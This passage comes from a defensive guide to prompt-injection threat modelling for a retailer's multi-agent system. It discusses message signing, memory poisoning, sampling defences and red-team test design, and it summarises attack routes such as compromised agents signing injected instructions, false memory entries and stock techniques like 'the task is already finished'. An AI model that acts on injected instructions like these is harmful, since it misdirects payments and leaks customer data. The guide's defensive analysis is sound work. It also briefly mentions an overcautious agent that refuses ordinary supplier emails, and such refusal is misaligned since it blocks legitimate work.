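The labels accumulate quickly because text from most of the retailer's sources can reach most of the system. After a few tasks, nearly every memory entry would have nearly every label, and a strict rule would block much of the ordinary work, as it did in Choi and colleagues' tests. Separate contexts help here too, because a worker that reads only one email produces a report that needs only that email's label.

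### What a signature on a message proves

Paul and Nandy added four controls to their financial-document system, first one at a time and then together. The table gives the attack success rates for the 14 routes, grouped by category:

| Controls | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
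| Checks on everything that enters or leaves an agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Permissions for each role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The reported overall rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting every route equally gives the same 31.2%, but it gives 3.2% for the last row, not 4.2%. The payloads were fixed and the models date from 2024, so an adaptive attacker might do much better.

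The delay was small, at 225 milliseconds for a workflow with 15 messages. False alarms may matter more. The model used to detect instructions flagged harmless text 2.3% of the time. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, about 29% of 15-message workflows would have at least one false alarm.

Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, and the receiver sets aside any message without a valid signature. A valid signature proves which agent sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show where the agent got its information. When the retailer's email agent reports the fake supplier's account number, it signs the report with its own key, so the signature is valid.

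All four message attacks in the study come from a real agent in the system, which would have a signing key. The route with the highest success rate, 36%, is by definition a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output. The agent would sign that output with its own key, so the instructions would carry a valid signature. Paul and Nandy argue that signing works because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but that reason doesn't apply to this attack.

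Their numbers don't fit this explanation either. They credit signing with preventing three of the four message attacks, but the fourth, an overlong message that pushes out the receiver's instructions, succeeded 28% of the time. Even if the other three never succeeded, the average would be 7%, not the reported 2.8%. Perhaps the researchers inserted the payloads into the message channel without a signature, which would simulate an attacker who has broken into the network. The provenance records could also have helped if receivers rejected messages with outside sources, but the study describes no such rule.

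Sharma tested unsigned and validly signed false entries separately, using an agent's memory instead of its messages. When signatures were not required, false entries succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Requiring a signature reduced this to 0% for unsigned entries, but false entries with a valid signature still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time.

The attacker in this threat model can't write to the retailer's internal message channel, so signing messages would do little on its own to block the ranked attack paths. It would still stop someone who gets into the network from removing provenance labels.

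### Defending the memory store

Because signatures can't stop an agent from saving a false claim, Sharma adds random sampling. For each question, the software retrieves the 20 closest entries, picks five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judging model groups the answers by what they claim, and the software uses the most common one. One false entry can affect only the samples that include it.

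With one false entry among 20, each sample of five has a 25% chance of including it. The attack needs at least three of the five samples, so even if the model always believes the entry, the chance of success is:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The measured rate was 8.0%. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the false entry itself. The entry was retrieved every time, but the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

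The protection weakens quickly as the number of false entries grows. With three among 20, the upper limit rises to 68.4%. In a smaller store with ten genuine entries, three false ones succeeded 92.7% of the time. The retailer's agents save a summary after every task, so they can copy a false account number into more entries without further work by the attacker. The store would have to group entries that come from the same email and count them as one, which again requires provenance labels.

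Each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. The judge is also a weak point because it has to label answers as correct, malicious or neither, and at the retailer no model could know which of two account numbers is genuine. Software could count matching account numbers instead, but Sharma didn't test this. A simpler defence, which compares the answer with one given without memory, let through 3.8% in the same store, though without a mathematical limit. Sharma leaves for future work systems where one agent writes to another's memory.

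For supplier payments, a file that agents can't edit is cheaper and more reliable than defended retrieval. Defended retrieval makes more sense for memories that can't be checked against an official record, such as what a customer said last month.

### Two controls on the web path

The retailer's team picks two controls for its highest-ranked path. It turns the web research agent's report into a form with fields for supplier, product, price and page address. It also restricts the outgoing email tool so that it sends a customer's details only to the address on that customer's record.

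The effects below are invented, like the earlier probabilities. Suppose the form reduces the research agent's chance of passing on a planted request from 5% to 1%. Suppose the email check misses 2% of harmful messages, perhaps because one old template bypasses it. The router's 30% chance of acting on a request, the ten research tasks a month and the $50,000 loss stay the same.

| Controls | Chance per research task | Expected monthly loss |
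|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% | $7,500 |
| Form | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3% | $1,500 |
| Email check | 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.03% | $150 |
| Both | 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006% | $30 |

The $30 figure holds only if the controls fail independently. If every payload that gets past the email check also gets through the form, the form adds no protection and the loss is $150.

The calculation also covers only outgoing email, while the web research agent can send data out in a web request. If that route was originally as likely to succeed and as costly as the email route, the form would reduce its loss to $1,500 and the email check wouldn't affect it. The path would still cost the retailer about $1,530 a month. The team can close this route by having the software refuse to pass anything from the customer database to the web research agent. The agent could then no longer do tasks that need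 customer data, but it has few of those.

### Testing a path from end to end

A test of one agent can't show whether a payload reaches a sink three agents away. The team can test the whole path with a harmless marker, which is a distinctive piece of text that appears nowhere else in the system. For the email path, the marker could be an invented supplier's account number:

1. Set up a copy of the system with the same models, instructions and permissions, and a realistic amount of memory. Replace the payment provider and the mail server with programs that only record what they receive.
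2. Email the marker to the test mailbox from outside, in an ordinary message about a change of bank, so that it goes through the same filters and converters as real mail.
3. Search every saved context, message and memory entry for the marker.
4. Start a new session and send an invoice from the invented supplier.
5. Check which account number, if any, reaches the payment recorder.
6. Repeat the test without the marker, then with each control switched off in turn.

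Runs without the marker are a useful comparison because an agent may reword a text and still act on it. If the router treats the supplier differently only after the email, the email had an effect even if a search doesn't find the marker. Switching off one control at a time shows which controls stop the attack. If the sink check blocks every payment, the system is safe for now, but the earlier controls may all have failed.

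The marker shows where text can travel but doesn't measure how often a skilled attacker would succeed. For that, the team needs people who know how the controls work and try to defeat them, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. On a subset of their tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in their competition, so a retailer whose two testers fail to break its system has only weak evidence that the system is secure.

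Code should check what the sink recorded to determine whether an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as graders can be fooled, and they verified their own attacks by hand.

If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%, but confirming the 0.006% in the table would take about 50,000 failures in a row. It is more practical to test each control separately, then look for payloads that bypass several at once.

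Every test should also include ordinary tasks, run before and after the team adds a control. An agent that refuses to read any email from a supplier would pass all the security tests but fail at tasks that depend on those emails.

### When thousands of attacks are nearly the same

A large number of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean that testing was thorough, because automated tools can produce attacks by the thousand. He et al. compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B. RL-Hammer collected 4,282 successful attacks but broke only 33.39% of the tasks, while PISmith collected 7,132 and broke 68.75%.

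The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each collection to resist injections, and tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The most effective attack succeeded on 19 tasks (47.5%) against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and on 11 (27.5%) against the other. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, although the copy trained on the larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* also points out that the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break.

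He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept rewording a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure techniques instead, the researchers had a model describe how each attack diverts the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They broke the descriptions down into a small set of shared components. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those components explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. A tool that He and colleagues rewarded for finding new techniques reached about 0.60.

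That tool collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the others, and training on them gave the best resistance in all four comparisons. A large collection is therefore fine if it is varied. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgment, so the scores only roughly indicate how many techniques each tool found.

The retailer should count its tests by path and technique. Five hundred versions of "a manager approved this refund" test only one technique on one path. They don't cover a forged staff note or a claim that stays in memory for three weeks. Help Net Security suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested, how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

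### When to redo the threat model

Some changes affect one row of the channel table, while others can change every path:

| Change | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| A new agent, tool, trigger or data store | The channel table and the trace |
| A new reader for an existing store, such as an agent that summarises the logs | The store's entry and every path through it |
| Wider permissions, or a higher limit on refunds | The trace, the losses and the sink checks |
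| A different model, or new instructions for an agent | All tests on paths through that agent |
| A change to a tool's description, a file converter or a message format | The tests on that channel, with a look at saved contexts |
| Longer retention of memory entries | The number of readings per entry, and the chance that copies spread |
| A connection to another company's agent | The list of possible writers, and every path from the new channel |
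| The end of a step that a person used to approve | The sink's checks and its expected loss |
| A sharp rise in messages on one channel | The ranking |
| An incident, or a marker that turns up somewhere unexpected | The trace first, because the diagram may be missing an arrow |

Many of these changes come from people who don't think of them as security decisions. A developer may switch to a cheaper model, or a manager may raise the refund limit before Christmas. The retailer can catch most of them by keeping models, instructions, permissions and limits in files that nobody can change without alerting the owner of the threat model. Changes at an outside provider won't appear in those files, so the software should also compare each tool's description with the approved version and stop using the tool if the two differ.
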